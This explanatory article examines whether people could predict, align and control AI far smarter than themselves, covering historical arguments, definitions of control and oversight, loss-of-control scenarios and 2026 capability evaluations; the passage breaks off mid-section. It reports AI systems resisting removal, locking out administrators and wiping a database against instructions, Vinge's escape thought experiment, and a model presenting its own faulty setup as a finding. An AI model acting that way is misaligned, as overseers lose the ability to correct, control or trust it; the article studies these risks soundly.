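# Can people still predict, align and control AI that exceeds human intelligence?

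## What exactly is claimed, and where did the idea come from?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds people at virtually every intellectual task. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether people could stay in charge of such a system, and some have concluded that they could not. On that view, people could no longer predict what the system will do, align it (get it to pursue what the people it serves intend or value), or control it (direct, limit, correct or stop it, whatever it is trying to do).

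The first step in the argument is that AI overtakes people in three domains. In the economic domain, which covers producing and trading, AI leads once an AI-managed factory can design, make and sell a water pump more cheaply than any firm with human managers. In the strategic domain, which covers planning against opponents, AI would lead if, for example, it entered a trade negotiation having already worked out every fallback position of the human delegation. In the epistemic domain, which covers finding out and judging what is true, AI leads when it proves theorems that no mathematician could prove, and even more clearly if no mathematician can tell whether the proofs are right.

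After that, people would no longer be the reference class for intelligence, the group of cases researchers use to measure it and make predictions about it. Prediction, alignment and control would then fail. Some writers add that human influence would survive only in choices already made, such as how developers trained the system, and that nobody could revise those choices.

No link follows automatically from the one before. Someone who cannot predict a chess program's next move can still unplug the computer, so being unable to predict a machine does not by itself mean losing control of it. A machine can also be far ahead of people in one domain and useless in the other two.

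### From Turing to Bostrom

In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Even if people could keep the machine subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", he expected them to feel humbled.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, reasoned in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings", which researchers today would call alignment.

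A year later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) traced the danger to machines' speed instead. He granted that people might come to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but that understanding could come too late, because a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing. This danger doesn't require a machine cleverer than its makers, though Wiener expected cleverness to make matters worse, since "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He could already point to draughts programs that beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning.

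The passage that later writers quote most comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could build better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who repeat the passage often drop this proviso. The proviso is important because it makes control depend on alignment. People would learn how to restrain the machine from the machine itself, and would have to trust the answer. Good also gave up on predicting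 the generations that machines would design, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good nonetheless opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would leave people unable to prevent the machines from taking over. He said so in a biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant.

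*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) applied the word "singularity", which John von Neumann had used for runaway technological change, to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote that past that point "our models must be discarded" and the change would be "beyond any hope of control". Vinge gave two arguments that control would fail. The first was a thought experiment in which a prisoner thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The second was that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would also make the machine less able, so human competition would favour more dangerous designs. Vinge admitted to having only analogies for what comes after the singularity.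 People would still be free to set the "initial conditions", but Vinge warned that, like someone starting an avalanche, they might not know which nudge is the right one.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters (quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). Like Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, this specifies a level of ability but not how a system reaches it.

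*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at the AI developer Google DeepMind, has since set a higher standard. It reserves the term for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For scale, it imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and a system that reliably does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper fixes the date because better tools make people more capable, so the standard would otherwise keep rising.

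As of December 2026, no system comes near either definition. AI does exceed people at many separate tasks. Genewein and colleagues list results including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and a run in which AI found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. But AI's abilities remain uneven, and they judge that present models are not yet general enough to count as human-level AI (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks.

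### Alignment, control and oversight

The legal study *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) criticizes writers for often conflating the control problem and the alignment problem. Another, *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), distinguishes the control problem (whether people could contain or deactivate a system) from the alignment problem (whether its goals would stay consistent with human values).

Suppose an AI system operates a city's flood barriers. If its goals match the residents' and it closes the barriers when it should, but the engineers can't override it or switch it off, the system is aligned but not controlled. The residents are safe as long as its goals stay good and it keeps up with any changes in what they want. Now suppose the designers instead rewarded the system for keeping the shipping channel open, so it leaves the barriers open too long in a storm and an engineer closes them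 by hand. This system is misaligned but controlled, and the residents' safety depends on the engineer staying alert.

Oversight is watching and judging what a system does so that people can find and correct its errors. Official documents often treat it as part of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for instance, defines control as the ability to exercise oversight and to adjust or halt unwanted behaviour. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates the two. It uses "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight works through policy and governance or takes place after the fact, and it detects failures, remedies them, or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. For example, an alarm that flags odd behaviour is a form of oversight, but it prevents nothing unless an operator can then throw a switch, which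 is a form of control.

Control also depends on knowing when to intervene, as Wiener illustrated with a bottle factory. The owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the factory on any day of those six months, but nobody knew there was a reason to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but patients fall over because they can't sense where their limbs are.

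Manheim and Homewood also say that control needs either limits set in advance or a person who can judge the situation as it unfolds, while oversight needs, above all, the ability to recognise a failure. This makes Wiener's point about speed more precise. Speed prevents control when the task is open-ended and nobody can write the limits down beforehand. A fuel injector runs far too fast for a human to supervise, yet engineers control it well because they can describe the whole device and its working conditions in advance. Their example of a failure of understanding is closer to present AI. Software tests can check code changes that a language model makes, but a person watching the changes adds little, since even the programmers who maintain a complex system often do not know what a change will do.

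### Degrees of loss of control

"Loss of control" covers anything from a nuisance to the end of the species. At Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of control being lost. Only 12 gave enough detail for anyone to estimate the economic damage. They placed those 12 on a scale of severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguished three degrees:

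| Degree | What happens | Example | Of the 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain; damage below about $1.4 billion | A coding agent wipes a company's database against instructions | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | An AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Human extinction | 4 |

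The lower threshold comes from a US government assessment of national risks, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. The database incident really happened, but they decline to call it loss of control at all. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and a literal reader could say that this has already happened. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which rules the incident out. Anyone who claims that people have, or have not, already lost control of AI should therefore say which definition they are using.

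The scale is a useful but rough measure of harm. It uses the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so it cannot rate a scenario as mild but irreversible. It is less good as a measure of control. Stix and colleagues leave out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is too uncertain to price, and they leave out benign outcomes altogether. Their graph would therefore omit the city with flood barriers that work very well but that nobody can override, even though that city has lost control as completely as any of the others.

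### How strong is the claim?

People who say that control will break down may be making any of three claims, and different evidence would refute each.

The strongest version of the claim is that no method could, even in principle, let people predict, align or control a system far enough above them in intelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues this about control, comparing permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), he argued in an interview that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more while the system modifies itself, with no second chance because the risk is existential. One sound demonstration that people can control such a system would refute the claim, but success with weaker systems would not. Critics can also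 reply that the argument is only about guarantees, and that people might keep control for a very long time without ever being able to prove that they will.

A weaker claim is that breakdown grows with the capability gap, the distance between a system's abilities and those of whoever oversees it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that developers have so far relied on human evaluators to notice and penalise bad behaviour, and that the assurance this gives "rapidly" breaks down once systems outgrow the evaluators' ability to notice or understand what is bad. Researchers can test the claim now by having weak overseers supervise stronger systems. It would be false if the overseers kept catching the same share of errors as the gap widened over a large range. The same result over a small range would be weak evidence against it, because the share might fall at larger gaps.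 A steep decline under today's methods would not show whether better methods would make the decline less steep.

The third version is that breakdown is likely in practice under present conditions, because developers will not have adequate methods in time or will not use them, even though such methods may well be possible. Vinge's remark about competition and Good's 1998 note both fall under this version. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places a form of it at the centre of what it calls the extinction doctrine, whose adherents hold that the field is not on track to have techniques for controlling superintelligence by the time it builds one. Developers could refute this version by establishing a track record of showing that their controls work on each more capable system before it goes into use, and of holding back the systems on which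 they do not. An enforceable treaty could also make the prediction false without exposing any error in the reasoning behind it.

The two weaker versions of the claim could still be true if the strongest were refuted. A proof of the strongest version would not show that anyone is about to build a system it applies to.

### The main camps

One camp, including Yampolskiy, holds that lasting control of a superintelligence is unattainable. A second expects to extend oversight step by step as systems improve. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argues that gradual development and countermeasures will keep the risks manageable. A third rejects the premise of a vast gap between human and AI intelligence, either because its members see no credible near-term path to superintelligence or because they expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economic and political order.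 Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine accept the vast gap, expect whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate the world, and assume that the winner will be able to control it.

The camps differ less over values than the tone of the debate suggests. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk made by guests on a long-running interview podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk in thousands of pairs. Of the root disagreements, 40% were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about what is good or bad. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the arguments they give in an interview may not be their real reasons, but Koçak and colleagues cite a months-long effort to bring opposed experts together that came to the same conclusion.

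Much of the third camp's case depends on how capability grows with computing power. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains in hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithms (3 times), and round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. Ten more years at that rate would mean a factor of ten billion. If capability rises in proportion, a vast gap is hard to avoid. But if each further step in capability requires several times as much computing power as the last, those ten years would bring only linear progress. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which will happen.

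## Would people stop being the standard for measuring intelligence?

Researchers usually describe an AI system's abilities by comparing it with people. For example, they report that a model finished a game in fewer moves than the median player, or that it failed at a task a competent employee does every week. If AI far exceeds human intelligence, such comparisons may stop being informative, which is part of what writers mean when they say that people would no longer be the reference class for intelligence.

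"Reference class" also has a meaning in statistics that matters more for control: a set of past cases used to predict a new one. An insurer uses the records of other 19-year-olds to predict how often a 19-year-old will crash, and a prison guard uses what earlier inmates tried to guess what a new inmate might try. If people stopped being the reference class in this sense, knowing about people would no longer help predict what an AI will do.

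Even when people no longer work as a standard for measuring an AI's intelligence, their behavior can still help predict what it will do. When a grandmaster visits a village chess club, the members can't measure how strong the grandmaster is, because they lose every game. They can still predict, from what they know of other people, that the grandmaster will castle early, hate losing and get hungry. Conversely, a program that picks legal moves at random would rank last in the club, but no human's games would help predict its next move. Prediction from human behavior fails when a system is unlike people, which can happen at any level of ability. Language models learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is some reason to expect them to have human habits even where they outperform everyone.

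### A measure with no people in it

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that does without people altogether. Genewein and colleagues, whose team includes both of them, describe it as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. A task is computable if a computer program could simulate it and keep the score. In symbols:

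score = the sum, over all tasks, of 2^(−K) × (the agent's score on the task)

Here K is the task's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the task's weight. There are infinitely many tasks, so the weights have to shrink for the sum to be finite. Giving simpler tasks more weight is a version of Occam's razor.

Suppose there were only three tasks, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and that a person and an AI scored as follows:

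| Task | Weight | Person's score | AI's score | Person's weighted score | AI's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.113 |
| Weighted total | | | | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Average with equal weights | | 0.53 | 0.73 | | |

When each extra bit halves the weight, the person wins by 0.60 to 0.56. If each extra bit cut the weight to 60% of the previous one instead, the AI would win by 0.78 to 0.76, and with equal weights it would win by 0.73 to 0.53. So which of them is more intelligent depends on the weights.

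The complexities also depend on the language the programs are written in. In another language, the 3-bit task might need 1 bit and the 1-bit task 3, and the AI would then win by 0.71 to 0.34. Switching languages provably changes lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be large. No program can compute K in every case, so nobody can calculate the full score of anything. A 21-bit task also counts only about a millionth as much as a 1-bit task. Most things people care about would take far more than 21 bits to specify, so doing brilliantly at any one of them barely changes the total.

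Genewein and colleagues say that they don't use the measure literally. They use it to describe a continuum of intelligence on which people have no special place. The continuum ends at AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score but that no computer could run exactly. In theory, then, intelligence can be measured without using people as the standard. Genewein and colleagues suggest that readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of "current and future human interest", though a strict limit would void many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. Under that restriction, people would still choose the tasks, even if they got the lowest scores on them.

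### Superintelligence as a multiple of people

For practical purposes, Genewein and colleagues return to comparing AI with people. They require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts, given ten years and 2010 technology, on virtually all tasks. A group that size is about as large as a specialised research field or a large corporation. This definition excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which is superhuman only at predicting the shapes of proteins. A system that performed at expert level on all tasks, but no higher, would fall between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

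They fixed the date because human performance is, in their words, a "moving target". The fixed date also closes a loophole, since people could otherwise match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, on which a system is superintelligent once it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping. They set it aside for two reasons. First, it might be a much harder standard to meet, because people who use AI to extend their own abilities could still contribute long after the system had surpassed every group working without AI. Second, it makes it easy for readers to conclude that people would have no role left. They argue that even if nobody could contribute any useful thinking, getting anything people find worthwhile out of the system would still require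 people.

Under this definition, people will always be the standard, because it defines superintelligence by comparison with them. But nobody can apply the standard directly, since that would require isolating tens of thousands of experts for a decade with old computers. In some fields, evaluators could estimate the result from history, for example by picking problems that a whole discipline worked on for decades and failed to solve, but most tasks have no such record. The definition also can't rank two systems that both qualify as superintelligent, even if the gap between them is as large as the gap between the weaker one and people.

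### Is there any such thing as "smarter than people"?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He thinks minds differ along many dimensions, while people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness in decibels, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses higher up and AI eventually off the chart. No one has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly expects AI to be alien rather than higher, and the results of progress to be "extra-human".

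The three-task example supports Kelly up to a point. When one mind is better at some tasks and worse at others, there is no fact about which is smarter until someone decides how much each task counts. This is also true of real systems. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general capability index of the research organisation Epoch AI, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra sets a record on mathematics, but on software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167.

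But a single scale is unnecessary if one side is ahead on everything. If the AI in the example scored 0.95 on the easy task instead of 0.5, it would beat the person on all three tasks and get the higher total whatever the weights. And it only needs to lead on the dimensions relevant to the question. People worried about being outmanoeuvred by an AI that plans, persuades and writes software better than they do would not be reassured if it were worse than them at an unrelated task.

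Kelly answered that no mind can be best at everything, because engineering involves trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does each job worse than the proper tool. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them. One could reply that a large hospital is better than a village doctor at nearly everything simply because it is bigger. Trade-offs apply between designs with the same resources, and AI systems can have far more computing power than a brain. Besides, if people lose control of AI, it will be to machines as a class, and Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of running copies as one superintelligence. Kelly's objection then reduces to a prediction that people will stay ahead on some dimension that matters, and test results are relevant to that prediction.

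### Uneven results in 2026

People have already lost their lead over AI on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test, every leading model scored below 1%, according to the trade publication R&D World. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and in another run it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public with no special gift for puzzles.

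How far ahead Astra is depends on the conditions. It scored 99.9% using OpenAI's own software, which carried its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. When it had to rely on notes it wrote for itself, its best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% run also cost about $19,000, enough to pay human players for more than a thousand games. Even so, ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to keep their lead in using few actions. Evaluators who use earlier AI systems instead of people as a guide to AI can evidently be wrong too.

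Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is closer to a scientist's job. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The people and models taking the test only described their experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all, so programming skill made little difference. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the best expert attempt at each task became the baseline. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

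Claude Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of hiring the experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was very probably better than the best expert attempts, but how much better is uncertain. An AI did all the experts' coding, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The human standard again depended on which tools Jaffe and Sherburn counted as part of a person.

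Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" of AI's intelligence growing exponentially. TasteVal provides some evidence for one narrow skill. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only final scores for the same models and tasks, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

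People were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Its multiplier of 1.68 was statistically indistinguishable from the experts', so people could still measure its performance by a human standard. But a manager who expected it to work like a good human researcher would have greatly overestimated how often it repeated experiments.

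Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the submissions for originality. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this result doesn't show a human advantage. Nearly three-quarters of the experts' submissions combined known components, and most of the rest followed an existing recipe. A bigger concern is that real research seldom provides a clear score to optimize. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never tried the tasks with the scoring hidden.

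*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The test has no independent measure of quality, so the correct answer is whichever proposal experienced researchers preferred. Ten researchers rated proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and rated the proposals again. On the 92 pairs in the final test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. Almost every other model scored within noise of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Strength at other work did not help much, as Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

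With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The human standard is also unreliable. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and agreement reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues kept just the pairs where an expert felt confident and saw a wide gap in quality. A reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. Still, superior taste that the experts failed to appreciate can't fully explain the models' low scores, because swapping the order of two proposals, which has no bearing on their quality, moved some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

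Results are similar for ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular tasks of Epoch AI's staff and graded them to the same standard. The two best models met 65% of the criteria. They did well on coding and data analysis but worse on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's capability index, met the employee standard.

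Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but removing tasks as soon as AI masters them means that people could go on looking superior on the test until almost no tasks were left.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls current AI "Jagged AGI" because it is as good as most human experts at many intellectual tasks on a computer but well behind people in important parts of others. So the reply to Kelly, that AI could be ahead on every dimension that matters, describes a possible future system, not one that exists in December 2026. But after ARC-AGI-3, it would be rash to assume that any particular gap is permanent.

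### When nobody can set or mark the test

AI already scores at or near the maximum on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, and describes both as the ceiling. A blog post by the economist Tabarrok (2026), *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, highlights TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, a typical one of which would take a world expert up to a day. Astra answered 98% correctly for under $3 a problem.

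A score of 98% on 50 problems means that one answer was marked wrong. A flawless solver would get that score if the answer key contained a single mistake, and an evaluator who could not do the physics would be unable to tell whether the solver or the key was wrong.

People can set and mark some tests that they could never pass. Anyone with a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers, ask for the factors, and check the reply with one multiplication. Similarly, in TasteVal a program scores each submission on data that the contestant has not seen, so no judge has to understand how the contestant did it. Programs can also check mathematical proofs. These tests all need a result that a program can check, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and why they list that choice among the reasons their figures may overstate the models' abilities.

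Another option is to measure AI systems against each other, as Jaffe and Sherburn were already doing. When a model passes the experts' best score, it gets credit only for how quickly it reached that score, not for any further progress. So they compared the newest models with an older one, Opus 5.0, and converted the result into human terms. If a new model is twice as efficient as the old one, and the old one is 1.25 times as efficient as the experts, the new model scores 2.5. Human performance remains as a unit, much as the horse does in horsepower. New models can be rated this way without testing people again, but the rating measures only efficiency.

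Evaluators can also use AI to mark submissions. In TasteVal, Fable 5.0 judged how original each submission was, and a marker based on Opus 5.5 looked for cheating, with people confirming every case it flagged. This works as long as people can confirm the cases, but it doesn't catch cheating that the marker misses. ARC Prize is looking into how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. A baseline of 500 members of the public seems unlikely to be useful for either.

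The problem is worst where human judgment is the only source of correct answers. Suppose the experts' labels in TASTE are right 80% of the time. A perfect judge of research would then score 80%, and a model that had learned to copy the experts' mistakes would score higher. The experts' rating scale for proposals has the same limit. Its top mark, 5, means a proposal is comparable to one from a full-time AI safety researcher, so a proposal far better than any researcher could write would also get a 5, provided the experts could see it was good.

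## Can people predict a system that is smarter than they are?

Suppose an AI system far better than any human manager runs a large container port. People might try to predict its next action, such as which ship it will unload next, or an outcome, such as whether the ships will leave on time. They might also try to predict the course of a society, such as what will happen to trade, wages and politics once most ports, shipping lines and governments rely on such systems. People can be very bad at one of these kinds of prediction and good at another, so "AI will be unpredictable" is too vague to evaluate until someone says which kind they mean.

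### The next action

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof that people can't predict the actions of a superintelligence. It is a proof by contradiction, so it starts by assuming the opposite of what it aims to show:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the superintelligence would do.
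3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the assumption must be false.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its ultimate goals.

The proof works, but it rules out only perfect prediction. A person who gets even one decision in a million wrong can't make all the same decisions as the system, which is all the proof requires. It therefore allows excellent statistical prediction, such as knowing that the port system unloads frozen food before gravel 99 times out of 100. Yampolskiy concedes this, writing that unpredictability does not mean that "better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible".

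The proof also applies only to a person working unaided. Someone with a copy of the port's software could run it on tomorrow's list of ships and read off the answer without being any smarter than before. This has practical limits. The copy needs the same inputs as the original, and nobody can supply those in advance for a system that responds to the whole world. (Whether a general method could get the answer without running the program is a question about undecidability, the subject of some well-known theorems.)

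People can also often tell what a system won't do. However clever the port system is, it won't unload a ship that is 500 miles out at sea. Yampolskiy quotes a reply in which the physicist Michael Nielsen calls it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, since the laws of physics would still rule out some possibilities. In another example from the same literature, people can predict that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, because they know why chemistry doesn't allow it.

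Safety often needs only this kind of prediction. A bank doesn't have to know what a clerk will type next if it knows that the clerk can't open the vault. So Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability isn't enough to support his conclusion that "100% safe AI" will forever be impossible. He would also have to show that nobody can guarantee safety without predicting each action.

### The outcome

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted all its moves, since anyone who could do that could have beaten Kasparov too. But they knew it would try to win, and had good reason to expect it to beat almost anyone.

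Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take but fairly sure that they will achieve its goal. It is named after Vinge, who once wrote a story about a mind greater than a human one. The editor rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story.

Suppose a novice is playing chess against Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves. The novice has no idea which is best, so gives each a 5% chance, but still expects to lose. If Deep Blue were replaced by a program that picks one of the 20 moves at random, the novice would still give each move a 5% chance but would now expect to win. The novice should also interpret surprising moves differently. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, the novice has probably missed something, whereas the same move from the random program is probably a blunder.

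Chess ratings put numbers on this. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a score from which anyone can calculate how well one player should do against another. If a player's rating is *d* points below the opponent's, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, so an expected score of 9% could mean nine wins or eighteen draws in a hundred games.

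| Points below the opponent | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
| 200 | 1 / (1 + 3.16) | 24% |
| 400 | 1 / (1 + 10) | 9% |
| 800 | 1 / (1 + 100) | 1% |
| 1,200 | 1 / (1 + 1,000) | 0.1% |

The winner of a game becomes easier to predict as the gap in skill between the players widens. When the players are equal, a spectator can only guess, but a bet on a player rated 800 points higher is almost always right. However, the wider the gap, the harder it is for the weaker player to predict the stronger one's next move.

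This counts against the claim that prediction in general breaks down as the capability gap grows. Being able to predict the outcome is not necessarily good news, since a player who is 800 points behind can predict very accurately that they will lose. But it does mean people can sometimes judge a system by its goal and competence without foreseeing its actions. An AI system would have to do the same before approving the design of a smarter successor.

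### When nobody knows the goal

All of this depends on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. If its engineers had secretly built it to make games last as long as possible, spectators would still confidently predict a quick victory, and they would be wrong more often the better the program was at prolonging games. A competent agent's results depend less on luck and obstacles and more on its goal, so uncertainty about the goal makes the outcome uncertain too.

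People can predict some things about a system even when they don't know its goals. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, in which people find a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. If it had superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables were there to move electricity efficiently, because that is useful for a great many purposes.

Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggested inferring a superintelligence's goal from the values of the people who build it. People will build the first superintelligence, so forecasters could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, and expect the world to settle into a state that is desirable under one of those sets of values. This would narrow the possibilities a great deal, but only if the builders succeed in giving the system their values. The forecast would therefore depend on alignment,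 and could not reassure people who were unsure whether they had aligned the system.

People can also try to predict what a system will do from what it has done. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much observers can infer this way. They assume that an AI chooses whatever is best according to its internal model of the world, and that observers see its decisions and the results but not the model. They also assume that the AI has learned the true effects of its decisions in the setting where the observers watched it. The observers then try to work out which decisions the AI will not make in a new setting.

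In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. Doctors are thinking of using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original population, 40% of patients had that level naturally. B worked for all of them and A worked for half, so the AI would seem bound to choose B. But nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. The AI's model might predict that A would work for all of them and B for none, or the other way round. B's advantage over A, according to the AI, could therefore be anywhere between these two figures:

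- worst case for B: 0.40 − (0.20 + 0.60) = −0.40
- best case for B: (0.40 + 0.60) − 0.20 = +0.80

Since the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the observers can't rule out either treatment. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had that blood pressure naturally, and that the treatments worked for the same shares of them as before. The worst case for B would then be 0.90 − (0.45 + 0.10) = +0.35, so the observers could be certain that the AI would choose B. Past behavior is a good guide to what the AI will do when the new situation was already common.

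Bellot and colleagues also proved that if the observers and the AI know that some part of the world has changed, but have no information about how, the observers can't rule out any decision the AI might make. Watching the AI in several settings helps, as does data about the new setting.

These results assume that the observers know what the AI is trying to maximize. Suppose instead that it maximizes its own learned measure of health, which shows a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the real measure does. The guaranteed worst case for B then drops from −0.40 to −0.64. If the observers can assume nothing about how the two measures are related, the worst case drops to −1, the same guarantee they would have had without watching the AI.

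None of this depends on the AI being smarter than the observers. The medical AI makes one simple choice, and people still can't predict it. The theorems also apply only to observers who see just the system's behavior, so engineers who could read its internal model might predict it much better.

### Options nobody thought of

A novice who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still list the moves it might make. In most real-world situations, nobody can list every possible action. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't think of all the strategies open to it.

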